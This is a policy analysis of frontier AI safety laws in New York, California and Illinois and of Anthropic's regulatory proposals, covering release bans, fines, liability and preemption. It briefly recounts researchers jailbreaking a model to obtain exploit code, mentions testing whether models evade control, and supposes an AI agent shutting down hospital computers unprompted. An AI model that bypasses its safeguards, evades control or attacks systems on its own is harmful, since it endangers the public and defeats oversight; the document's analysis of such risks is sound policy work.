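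New York's final act contains one outright ban on deployment. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the developer must also pay a share of the new office's costs. The office can ask for more information, but the act gives it no express power to turn a company away because its model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs.

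### The ban New York's legislature passed

Under S. 6953-B, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025, a large developer "shall not deploy" a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model committing certain crimes without meaningful human involvement.

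In addition to the ban, the developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards" against the same risk before deployment. Its safety protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would test for the risk, including tests of whether someone could misuse or modify the model and whether the model could evade control. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

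The bill did not require any particular test or set up an approval process. Each company would have judged for itself whether a risk was reasonable. If the attorney general disagreed, the state could have asked a court for a penalty or an injunction, even if nobody had been hurt. An injunction could have taken the model off the market.

The ban was broader than its sponsor, Alex Bores, made it sound when he told the technology site TechSpective (2025) that "if their testing shows an unreasonable risk, they can't release that model". It did not depend on test results, so a company whose weak tests found nothing could still have violated it if a court later judged the risk unreasonable. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, lists the ban under strict liability in its *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Strict liability means responsibility without proof of fault. That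 label fits badly, because a court deciding whether a risk was unreasonable would naturally ask what precautions the company had taken. However, the attorney general would not have had to prove that the company knew of the danger.

"Deploy" also had a broad meaning that included a company's own use of a model, except for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance, so a developer could have violated the ban without releasing anything. In the 2026 text, the term covers only making a model available to a third party.

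The ban was narrower in cases of misuse than it looks. When another person inflicted the harm, the bill attributed it to the developer only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor", the person's conduct was foreseeable as a "probable consequence", and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented the harm. Someone other than the developer would nearly always carry out a biological attack. A developer could have argued that a terrorist's use of its model was possible but not probable.

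### How the ban disappeared

On 11 December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, citing a person familiar with the negotiations, that the governor's rewrite had dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and a requirement for safety standards that would reasonably reduce the risk of harm. According to City & State (2025), the talks seemed at first to have reached a stalemate, with Hochul treating her text as her best offer. The sponsors later won back some terms, but not the ban.

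Hochul doesn't mention the ban in the part of her signing memorandum that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes. She refers to "certain clarifications" and lists only additions. The amended act no longer forbids a company to deploy a model because it is dangerous, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. Cooley also lists an annual audit among the deletions, but S. 6953-B, the text that passed, has no audit clause.

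The amendment's opening findings still contain a trace of the old rule. Legislators write there that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models". California's act has nearly the same sentence. Legislatures use findings to explain why they acted, and the amendment attaches no penalty to them.

The definition of the danger widened at the same time. The 2026 text counts incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) points out that it also drops the "probable consequence" and "substantial factor" tests. These changes would have made a large difference if the law had a release condition, but without one they mostly increase what companies have to write about and report.

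### For and against a release condition

In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores defended his bill as a cure for competitive pressure, arguing that no company wants its models to cause harm but that a race to market punishes companies for being reasonable. He compared the bill to New York's cybersecurity rules, which already set minimum standards. When the law sets conditions for release, a careful company doesn't lose customers to a rival that skips the same precaution. Disclosure helps the careful company only if customers or journalists notice what the rival left out and care about it.

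The fullest legal defence came from Salib (2025), *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, a Lawfare commentary that the Institute for Law & AI republished. Kevin Frazier had opposed the bill partly because words such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous. Peter Salib replied that this objection would count against any law, since all laws contain broad terms. Lawyers distinguish rules, which spell out the required conduct in advance, from standards, which state a general requirement and leave courts to apply it. He thought standards had some advantages in a field where nobody yet knows the best precautions. The bill let companies choose among thousands of possible mitigations and required them to act reasonably about disasters that essentially all of them agreed their technology could cause.

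Salib also expected worse laws, or none, if critics held out for better drafting. New York's eventual law is more specific about paperwork and sets no minimum level of safety, which partly supports his prediction.

But his answer on vagueness is incomplete. Courts can apply a word like "reasonable" to drivers because they have decided thousands of similar cases. They have no such history with frontier models, so the first developer to face trial would have learned only then what "unreasonable" meant. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that the bill left the question open for later regulation or litigation. Regulation was unlikely to settle it, because the bill gave no agency the power to write rules. The 2026 amendment created an office with that power, but it also deleted the provision that most needed such rules.

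Proving a violation would have been harder than wording the requirement, because evaluation methods quickly become outdated. The attorney general would have had to prove the case, as in other civil suits, so uncertainty about the tests would have favoured the developer. If a law instead required developers to prove their models safe, the same uncertainty could stop nearly every release.

The American Enterprise Institute criticised the mandated testing in an earlier draft of the bill, arguing that the real danger of weapons of mass destruction comes from access to precursor materials, not from AI systems. Controls on materials are worth having whatever AI can do, but AI help with planning can still be harmful even with those controls in place. On a New York State Senate page, the bill's supporters cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known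 biological threat. OpenAI thought the model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices.

The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, warned legislative leaders that the bill would effectively block the release of open-source frontier models in New York. The concern is plausible because once a company has published a model's weights, other people can remove the safeguards and the company cannot recall the model. A risk that a company could contain in a hosted service may therefore be unreasonable in an open model. But if a model could help someone kill hundreds of people, being unable to withdraw it would be a reason for more caution.

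Some also fear that officials would misuse the power. New York's attorney general is an elected politician who might choose targets for political reasons, and a court order can cost a company far more than a fine. The bill's main protection against misuse was that only a court could impose a penalty or an injunction.

### The blocking power Anthropic proposed in 2026

Anthropic addressed both the danger and the fear of overreach in its June 2026 framework. It proposed requiring developers to test their models for the same four risks that the independent evaluator would assess, with civil penalties for developers that failed to do so. The duty to test would no longer depend on what a company had promised. Anthropic still proposed no particular tests or pass mark, and left the independent evaluator to judge how rigorous the developer's analysis was.

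The company also wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* presents this as a firm request. The framework is more tentative, listing blocking under "possible approaches", whereas most of its other provisions are recommendations. It also suggests that policymakers could start with something lighter.

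Under the approach it describes, a government agency would review the published documents and could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or independent evaluations.
- The evaluator was not disinterested or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

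A company could not avoid a finding of danger by skipping the evaluation or giving the evaluator too little time, because that would also be a violation. The agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could require the developer to restrict a model already in use.

Anthropic offered three safeguards against overreach, which legislators could combine as they chose. The first would require the agency to sue for any remedy instead of imposing it, though if a catastrophe was imminent, it could get a temporary order that would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. The second would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own opinion of a model's risk. The third would require it to hold equally capable models to the same standards and would let developers challenge its decisions in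 a fast-tracked court review.

These limits address much of the worry about political misuse, but they have drawbacks. The agency could do nothing about a danger that its own staff could see if the developer and its evaluator had both missed it. The word "significant" is also no more precise than New York's "unreasonable", though an evaluator with access to the model would apply it before any judge had to.

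The agency would also usually use this power late. A developer would publish its system card when it released a model and its risk report every six months, so the agency would normally see the evidence after release. Its ordinary remedy would then be to stop the developer's next model, and it could act against the dangerous one only in an extreme case.

### Releasing a model with a known biological risk

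A hypothetical release shows how much these rules differ. A large developer recruits volunteers with no laboratory training and finds that they can plan the production of a deadly virus with its new model but not without it. The company describes this result accurately in its system card and releases the model the same day, with no extra safeguards.

Under the July 2025 proposal, the release would probably be legal unless the company's framework ruled it out, because the company would have run its test, published the result and told no lies. If the framework did rule out the release, the attorney general could act, but the company could avoid a penalty by fixing the violation within 30 days. The public could use the model in the meantime.

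The result is the same under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, except that neither gives the company 30 days to correct a violation. Either state could fine a company that broke its own framework, but neither act provides for a court order to stop the release. The company could also rewrite its framework before the release. Both states allow 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it, so the new framework could appear weeks after the model, as long as the company did not mislead anyone about its compliance.

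The bill that New York's legislature passed would have given the attorney general a viable case, with the system card as the main evidence. The company would have argued that an attack was not a "probable consequence" of the release. But because it had added no safeguards, it would have struggled to show that it could not reasonably have prevented one. A court that found the risk unreasonable could have ordered the company to withdraw the model.

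Under the June 2026 framework, the outcome would depend on the company's conclusions as well as its test results. If the company admitted a significant risk of catastrophe in its risk assessment, the agency could seek a fine, a ban on the company's next models and perhaps restrictions on this one. If the company published the alarming test result but argued that the overall risk was low, the agency would have to wait for the independent evaluator to disagree.

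### The letter of 12 June 2026

In June 2026, the federal government forced two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline without using any frontier AI statute. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

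Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare*. The letter relied on export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive goods such as advanced chips to other countries. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

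Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to suspend access to the model to a report by Amazon researchers. They had jailbroken Fable 5, meaning they bypassed its safeguards, and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit. The letter included none of this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

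The government published less about its reasons. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model and issued the order "reluctantly" after it refused, according to the Miami Herald. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* was more sympathetic to the government than Anthropic was. It argued that if Fable's safeguards were easy to bypass, the risk could be large enough to prompt intervention in other technologies.

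On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at over 100. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new automated filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

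The order met almost none of the conditions in Anthropic's June framework. It took effect immediately without going through a court, identified no listed violation, and singled out one company for a capability that the company said rival models also had. Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

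Export controls were also a strange tool for the purpose. If Anthropic had been able to check citizenship, every American could have kept using a model that officials thought too easy to misuse. Americans for Responsible Innovation had argued seven months earlier that a federal law would need to give experts legal authority to respond to emergencies. Congress had not passed such a law, so the government used a power that already existed.

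Giving officials early access had not prevented the dispute. In the weeks before launch, Anthropic had worked with the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute to attack Fable 5's safeguards. On 2 June President Trump had also signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. But there was no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be before a government steps in. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much new capability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find.

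Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release. That promise is voluntary, like the executive order's request. The company wrote that such rules should be "codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all frontier developers.

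## Liability and penalties

A safety rule changes little if a company can break it cheaply. A law can raise the cost in several ways, which are easy to confuse:

- A civil penalty is a fine that the government seeks for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt. The money goes to the government.
- Liability for harm is a duty to compensate people injured by a product or by carelessness. It comes mainly from tort law, so it exists without any AI statute.
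- A private right of action lets individuals sue a company for breaking the statute itself.
- A safe harbour protects a company that meets certain conditions, either from penalties or from claims for compensation.

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal contains only civil penalties, softened by a 30-day right to cure. It neither creates nor limits liability for harm.

### What the silence means for an injured person

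Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether a new model will attack computer systems without being told to. The developer skips the test but certifies that it followed the framework. An AI agent running on the model later shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient whose operation is delayed suffers a permanent injury.

Under the July outline, the attorney general could seek a penalty for the skipped test and the false certificate. The patient would get none of the money. If the company ran the test and corrected the certificate within 30 days, it might pay nothing. Anthropic did not specify whether the 30 days start with the violation, its discovery or a notice from the attorney general, or whether a company gets another 30 days for a repeat violation.

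The patient could still sue under the state's ordinary tort law. In a negligence case, the patient would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and was careless, that this carelessness caused the injury, and how much the injury cost. Duty might be hard to establish because the patient was not the developer's customer. The developer could also blame the hospital's weak security or whoever set up the agent.

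The proposal would help the patient prove that the company was careless. The framework would show which precautions the company thought necessary, and the system card should show which ones it took. The company would have to keep its framework for five years, so a copy would probably still exist when the case reached court. Many courts also treat a breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, though the company could argue that a disclosure law sets no safety standard.

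But the silence would leave judges to decide whether the patient could also sue for a breach of the new law. Federal courts now rarely find such a right in a statute that doesn't mention one. If Congress passed the law, judges might also have to decide whether it displaced the patient's claim under state law. Dean Ball's draft federal bill addresses displacement in its opening findings, which list common law, the law made by judges, among the state laws to be preserved. Anthropic could have added a similar sentence to its outline.

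### Fines in the three states

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The four kinds of violation are failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with the company's own framework.

California has no general right to cure. In the hospital case, the Attorney General could seek a fine for the skipped test even if the company ran it the next day. SB 53's good-faith exemption gives companies some protection for honest mistakes, and a minor violation should bring a smaller fine. This seems a better way to protect companies than a grace period that also covers deliberate violations.

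New York's final act penalises the same four things, with a limit of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 had limits of $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster notes. Governor Hochul negotiated the reduction to balance safety with the state's plans for AI innovation, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois later adopted the reduced limits.

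The law firm Davis Polk points out that New York's act bans all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk but does not provide for enforcing the ban against smaller ones.

For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, California's maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue:

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.002, or 0.2%

A company with $500 million in annual revenue would take in $1 million, the amount of the fine, in less than 18 hours. A company with $20 billion would take it in about 26 minutes, and the fine would be 0.005% of its annual revenue. New York's $3 million limit is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smaller company and 0.015% for the larger one.

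These fines are too small to deter a large company that sees a real advantage in breaking the rules. If a new model would bring in $2 million a day, releasing it one day early would be worth twice California's maximum fine. If the company also expects only a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $250,000.

The limits on fines apply per violation, and neither California nor New York defines how to count violations. An attorney general might count each missing document and false statement separately. Ten violations in California could cost up to $10 million, or 2% of revenue for the smallest covered company. A state lawsuit would also attract publicity and might worry business customers. The fines are probably enough to make companies file their paperwork on time, but a company deciding whether to skip an expensive test has much more money at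 stake.

### Penalties that grow with revenue

Anthropic's June 2026 framework calls for penalties that "escalate with repeated violations and scale with global annual revenue" but gives no percentage. At a hypothetical rate of 1%, a company with $500 million in revenue would be fined $5 million, and one with $20 billion would be fined $200 million. Any fixed limit deters companies less as they grow. The $30 million limit that New York dropped would be 0.15% of the larger company's revenue.

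Global revenue is a crude basis for penalties on a company that earns most of its money outside AI. At a rate of 1%, a conglomerate with $400 billion in sales could owe $4 billion for one late incident report. A legislature could avoid this by tying the rate to the seriousness of the violation, or by counting only revenue from AI, as Anthropic does elsewhere in the document to decide which companies the rules cover.

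The June framework has no right to cure. It would penalize developers that failed to carry out required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, and those that misrepresented their compliance. It lists no penalty for failing to follow the safety framework, although developers would have a duty to follow it. A developer that did not follow its safety framework and admitted this in its annual certification might therefore escape a fine that California, New York or Illinois could impose. The July 2025 outline was broader, allowing penalties for any "material violations".

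| Rules | Largest fine per violation | Share of $500 million in revenue | Private suits for breaking the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 proposal | No amount given | Unknown | Not mentioned |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.2% | Only by employees, over retaliation; no express bar on others |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million | 2%, then 6% | None |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.2%, then 0.6% | Expressly ruled out |
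| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.2%, then 0.6% | Expressly ruled out, except by some employees |
| June 2026 framework | Rises with revenue and repetition | Depends on the rate | Not mentioned |

### Who can sue

The final RAISE Act bars private suits over violations of the act. It also preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law", so an injured hospital patient could still sue for negligence. Developers can still argue that some other person or factor was responsible for the harm. The act therefore gives the patient better evidence but no new right to sue.

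Hochul's rewrite gives victims no right to sue, and the business news site PYMNTS reported that the June 2025 version didn't either. Illinois lawmakers made the same choice, amending SB 315 to specify that private citizens cannot sue under it, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper.

It is less clear whether private parties can sue in California. Only the Attorney General can seek fines under SB 53, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the act doesn't expressly rule out private suits, unlike the New York and Illinois laws. California's unfair competition law lets people sue if they have lost money or property through an unlawful business practice. A victim might try to sue under that law over a breach of SB 53, but could at most get a court order or the return of money, and would still need tort law to get compensation for an injury. Like New York's act, SB 53 preserves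 existing remedies.

Employees covered by SB 53's whistleblower rules can sue for retaliation, and the act makes these cases easier to win. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. An appeal by the company doesn't by itself suspend a court order protecting the employee.

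With a private right of action, enforcement wouldn't depend on a single elected official with limited staff. But lawyers could use it to bring large claims over late or incomplete documents even when nobody was harmed. A legislature could allow private suits only where a violation contributed to an injury, though none of the three states did.

### Anthropic's own case for liability in 2024

A year before its disclosure proposal, Anthropic had argued for liability in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have required frontier developers to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, assess its risks and implement reasonable safeguards, subject to outside auditing.

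On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state could sue a company for an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. The company argued that AI safety was too new for this and that the state might be mistaken about which precautions worked. It wanted the bill to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes".

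Anthropic's alternative had three parts:

1. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety plan, whose contents they could choose.
2. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly enforce honesty, by making companies publish their plans and tell the truth about following them.
3. If a catastrophe happened and a weakness in the plan had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

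The detailed amendments also let the state act against a company that failed to implement its plan, or when a catastrophe was imminent. But Anthropic called the third part "the core of the proposal". It argued that no court would blame a laptop manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. An AI developer, it said, can train its model to refuse, so it has a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its safety plan.

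Liability for disasters would have given a company a reason to write a good plan without a regulator telling it what to include. A company that promised little would have saved money at first but been in a worse position in court after a disaster.

The legislature adopted many of the amendments. Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August, in a letter signed by Dario Amodei, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It still worried about the audit rules and about the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. It listed as one of the bill's main benefits the clarification that developers could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, with liability linked to the quality of their safety plans.

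In the letter, Amodei also clearly stated the objection that critics later made to disclosure-only laws. If a law required only transparency, he wrote, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". He thought it important to add "harder incentives", and suggested stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators rewarded for preventing them, or rules on insurance.

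In 2024 Anthropic clearly preferred liability to detailed rules set in advance. The July 2025 outline kept most of the first two parts of its 2024 plan and dropped the third. The outline's civil penalties are a stronger incentive than public disapproval, but they punish a company for breaking its promises, so a company can reduce its risk by promising less. The liability clause was meant to discourage this.

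Anthropic did not explain why it left out a liability clause. Its later complaint about SB 1047's technical mandates doesn't account for the omission, because that bill's liability clause contained no such mandates. The company may have wanted a bill that was easier to pass, or thought that existing tort law was enough. But in July 2024 it had described SB 1047 as mostly strengthening and clarifying existing tort law, which implies that the law was not clear enough on its own.

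### Why liability might work, and where it fails

If a company must pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, and the government doesn't need to know what those precautions are. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, argues that liability works better when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, while regulation works better when a company couldn't afford to pay for all the harm it might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. Shavell concluded that societies should generally use both.

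Frontier AI fits both halves of his analysis. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, as Anthropic argued in 2024, but the worst accidents could cost more than any developer owns. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a LessWrong post replying to Anthropic's July letter, gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion. The threat of a lawsuit gives that developer the right incentive when the damage is $1 billion, which it could pay, but it could not pay for a $400 billion catastrophe.

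A precaution that reduced the chance of the $400 billion catastrophe by one percentage point would save the public $4 billion on average. The developer can lose at most $5 billion, so the precaution is worth only $50 million to it. A developer guided only by liability would refuse to spend $100 million on the precaution, even though the public would gain 40 times that amount. The leading developers are now worth far more than $5 billion, which raises the limit on what they could pay. But much of a company's value depends on investors' confidence, and a disaster would destroy much of that value just as the victims began to file claims.

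The LessWrong reply therefore concludes that developers should be liable for merely creating a risk, as operators of nuclear power plants are. This is close to the pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic opposed, and it again raises the problem of deciding when a risk is too high.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way to keep the decision in the courts. When a company causes a smaller accident that it can afford to pay for, a court could add punitive damages for the larger disaster it risked. For example, if the fault behind a $10 million accident also carried a one-in-1,000 chance of a $400 billion catastrophe, the extra award could be $400 million. Companies would then pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe occurred. However, a court would have to estimate the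 one-in-1,000 figure, which experts could not agree on. The method also does nothing if no smaller accident comes first.

Mandatory insurance could provide more money for victims, and insurers might insist on precautions before covering a developer. But Weil and Mackenzie Arnold, in comments published by LawAI (2025) on the Californian expert group's draft report, described insurance as a complement to clear tort liability, not a replacement. Without clear liability, a company that doesn't expect to lose claims has little reason to buy much cover, and little reason remains for its insurer to police risks it won't have to pay for. Insurers also cap payouts, so victims would still bear the largest losses.

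Causation would also be hard to prove. After a biological attack, the victims' families would have to show that the attacker used a particular model, and that its help made a difference beyond what textbooks or a rival's model could have provided. The developer might hold the only records of the conversations, and if the attacker downloaded an open model and ran it privately, there might be no records. Incident reports and retained test results would make causation easier to prove, so disclosure and liability can support each other.

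Lawsuits also come after the damage. Defenders of liability answer that companies act in advance because they expect to be sued, which is true only of companies that believe the danger is real. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic presented this as an advantage, saying that sceptics of catastrophic risk could choose not to guard against dangers they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But most of the peril would fall on other people, who had no part in the decision. Liability is a good tool for ordinary injuries, such as the patient's, but for the catastrophes these laws address, it can only supplement rules that apply before release.

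### Bills to shield developers and bills to expose them

In 2026, Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, a bill supported by OpenAI that would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could qualify by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to the Illinois General Assembly's summary of the bill, *SB3444*, it could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making an agreement with an agency.

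Critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, as Munis reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026). The liability shield would have covered disasters involving biological and nuclear weapons. Perversely, a developer could have been sued for carelessness that seriously injured 99 people, but carelessness alone would not have made it liable for seriously injuring 100.

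Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Fortune that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". OpenAI said it supported the approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

Law professors sided with Anthropic. Weil told Munis that the bill offered "near total protection" in exchange for a very weak requirement, and called the approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when the activity is highly dangerous, and that it would be very hard to prove that a company had caused an AI disaster on purpose. Her point is strong, because a developer that sincerely misjudged a risk would not have been malicious, and often would not have been reckless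 either. The bill went back to the Senate's assignments committee on 22 May 2026. That July, Governor Pritzker signed SB 315, which has no such shield.

Anthropic also backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261. It would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and made them liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The bill did not extend this liability to catastrophes.

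Other legislators wanted to make developers easier to sue. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3590* (2026) would have allowed product liability claims over an AI system's defective design or inadequate warnings. This matters because courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In Congress, a House Democrat circulated a draft in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

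The safe harbours in the three state laws, which accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, are much narrower than the one in SB 3444. According to Wilson Sonsini, those in California and New York cover only incident reporting. A developer that opts for the federal standard but fails to meet it has broken the state law. These clauses do not protect developers from injured people's claims.

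In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic rejected a liability shield. It wrote that complying with a federal law should not give a developer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law, and that federal law should not displace common-law claims. Under this approach, the hospital patient could sue even a developer that had passed every required evaluation. The framework answers a question that the July 2025 outline left to judges, but only by preserving existing liability. Anthropic did not bring back its 2024 proposal to make developers share liability when a weak safety plan contributed to a catastrophe.

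The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn was less protective of the state courts' role. According to Hashim, it was written to stop those courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Suspending a model differs from awarding damages, but it is the remedy that matters most to people who have not yet been hurt. After the draft leaked, Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording on state law, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

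## What a federal law would do to the state laws

Illinois requires audits that California and New York do not, and New York requires incident reports much sooner than California does. Congress could end these differences by preempting the state laws, because the US Constitution makes federal law override state law.

A federal law can set a minimum and let states require more. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states have a higher one. Congress can also forbid states to go further, as it did when it barred them from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate. People debating AI law call a minimum a floor and a limit on the states a ceiling.

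If a federal floor lacks a duty, a state can add it. If a ceiling lacks it, the states can no longer enforce their own versions. Suppose Congress had enacted Anthropic's July 2025 proposal that autumn. As a floor, it would have let California demand incident reports from January 2026 and let Illinois add its audit the following summer. As a ceiling on frontier safety laws, it could have cancelled or prevented:

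- reports of critical safety incidents to California and New York,
- regular summaries for state officials of the risks from developers' internal use of their models,
- the bans on false statements about catastrophic risk itself,
- protection in California and Illinois for employees who report a serious danger that breaks no law,
- and the yearly audit in Illinois.

In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules for frontier AI, including six state bills, the European Union's code of practice and Anthropic's July proposal. Only Anthropic's lacked security measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. CSIS called the omission surprising, given how valuable the weights are to developers.

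CSIS also describes the states as test beds for AI policy. In July 2025, the month of Anthropic's proposal, California legislators added a requirement for an outside evaluator to SB 53, then removed it before the final vote. Illinois enacted a version of it a year later. A federal ceiling adopted in between would have blocked the Illinois requirement.

### What Anthropic said about one national rule

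Neither of Anthropic's July documents mentions preemption. The omission is understandable because the plan was meant for any level of government, and only Congress can preempt state law. But the company had stated its preference elsewhere. In June 2025 Amodei proposed that states pass narrow transparency laws that a national standard could later supersede, and Jack Clark wrote that a single national rule would be ideal.

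In December Anthropic wrote that it had "long advocated for a federal framework" and that the country now needed one "to ensure consistency". The post lists five core elements of the July plan, and preemption is not one of them.

A federal law that only set minimum requirements would not make the rules consistent across states, because states could still add their own. So Anthropic probably expected a federal law to displace at least some state rules, though it didn't say which ones or how strong the federal law would have to be. Its 2025 statements were compatible with a disclosure law that also limited the states.

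If Congress had copied the July outline without adding a preemption clause, courts would have had to decide whether the federal law displaced state laws. Courts sometimes find that it does so by implication, for instance because a company can't obey both laws or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. A developer could obey both by publishing a safety framework under the federal law and undergoing an Illinois audit. But Anthropic wanted a "lightweight and flexible" law, and if Congress had written that aim into the text, a developer could have argued that a more demanding state law obstructed it.

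### Would SB 53 do as a national standard?

In November 2025 ARI published a memo on what would happen if Congress modeled a federal law on SB 53. ARI called the act a good first step for a state but "woefully inadequate" for the whole country, and added that Governor Newsom, who signed it, had said that it "does a little, not enough". Anthropic's July proposal contains less than SB 53, so the memo's objections apply to it at least as strongly.

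ARI's main complaint was that California has no systematic way to check that companies keep their promises, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. ARI expected enforcement to reach only "fairly egregious cases". Under the July proposal, an attorney general would have even less information, without incident reports or internal-use summaries. A company caught in a violation would also have 30 days to fix it.

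To support the point, ARI quoted a report that Newsom's expert group had published three weeks before Anthropic proposed a law that relied only on transparency. The group wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can mislead the public despite the available evidence, as the tobacco industry did.

ARI also objected that a company can comply with SB 53 while promising almost nothing, and can drop a promise by publishing a new policy. The July outline has the same weakness, and unlike SB 53 it doesn't require the company to explain a change. As in its 2026 plan, ARI wanted federal agencies to set binding standards. It cited the first version of the RAISE Act as a better law. That version included the release ban that Governor Hochul negotiated away the next month.

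The memo is most persuasive on keeping the law up to date. State legislatures such as California's pass hundreds of bills a year, so California can amend SB 53 fairly easily. Changing a federal law can take years, even when there is general agreement that it needs changing. ARI therefore wanted an agency to have the power to adjust which developers and models the law covers, what a safety framework must contain, and which incidents companies must report. Anthropic's July outline doesn't give anyone that power. If a federal law barred the states from acting and then became outdated, nobody could fix it quickly.

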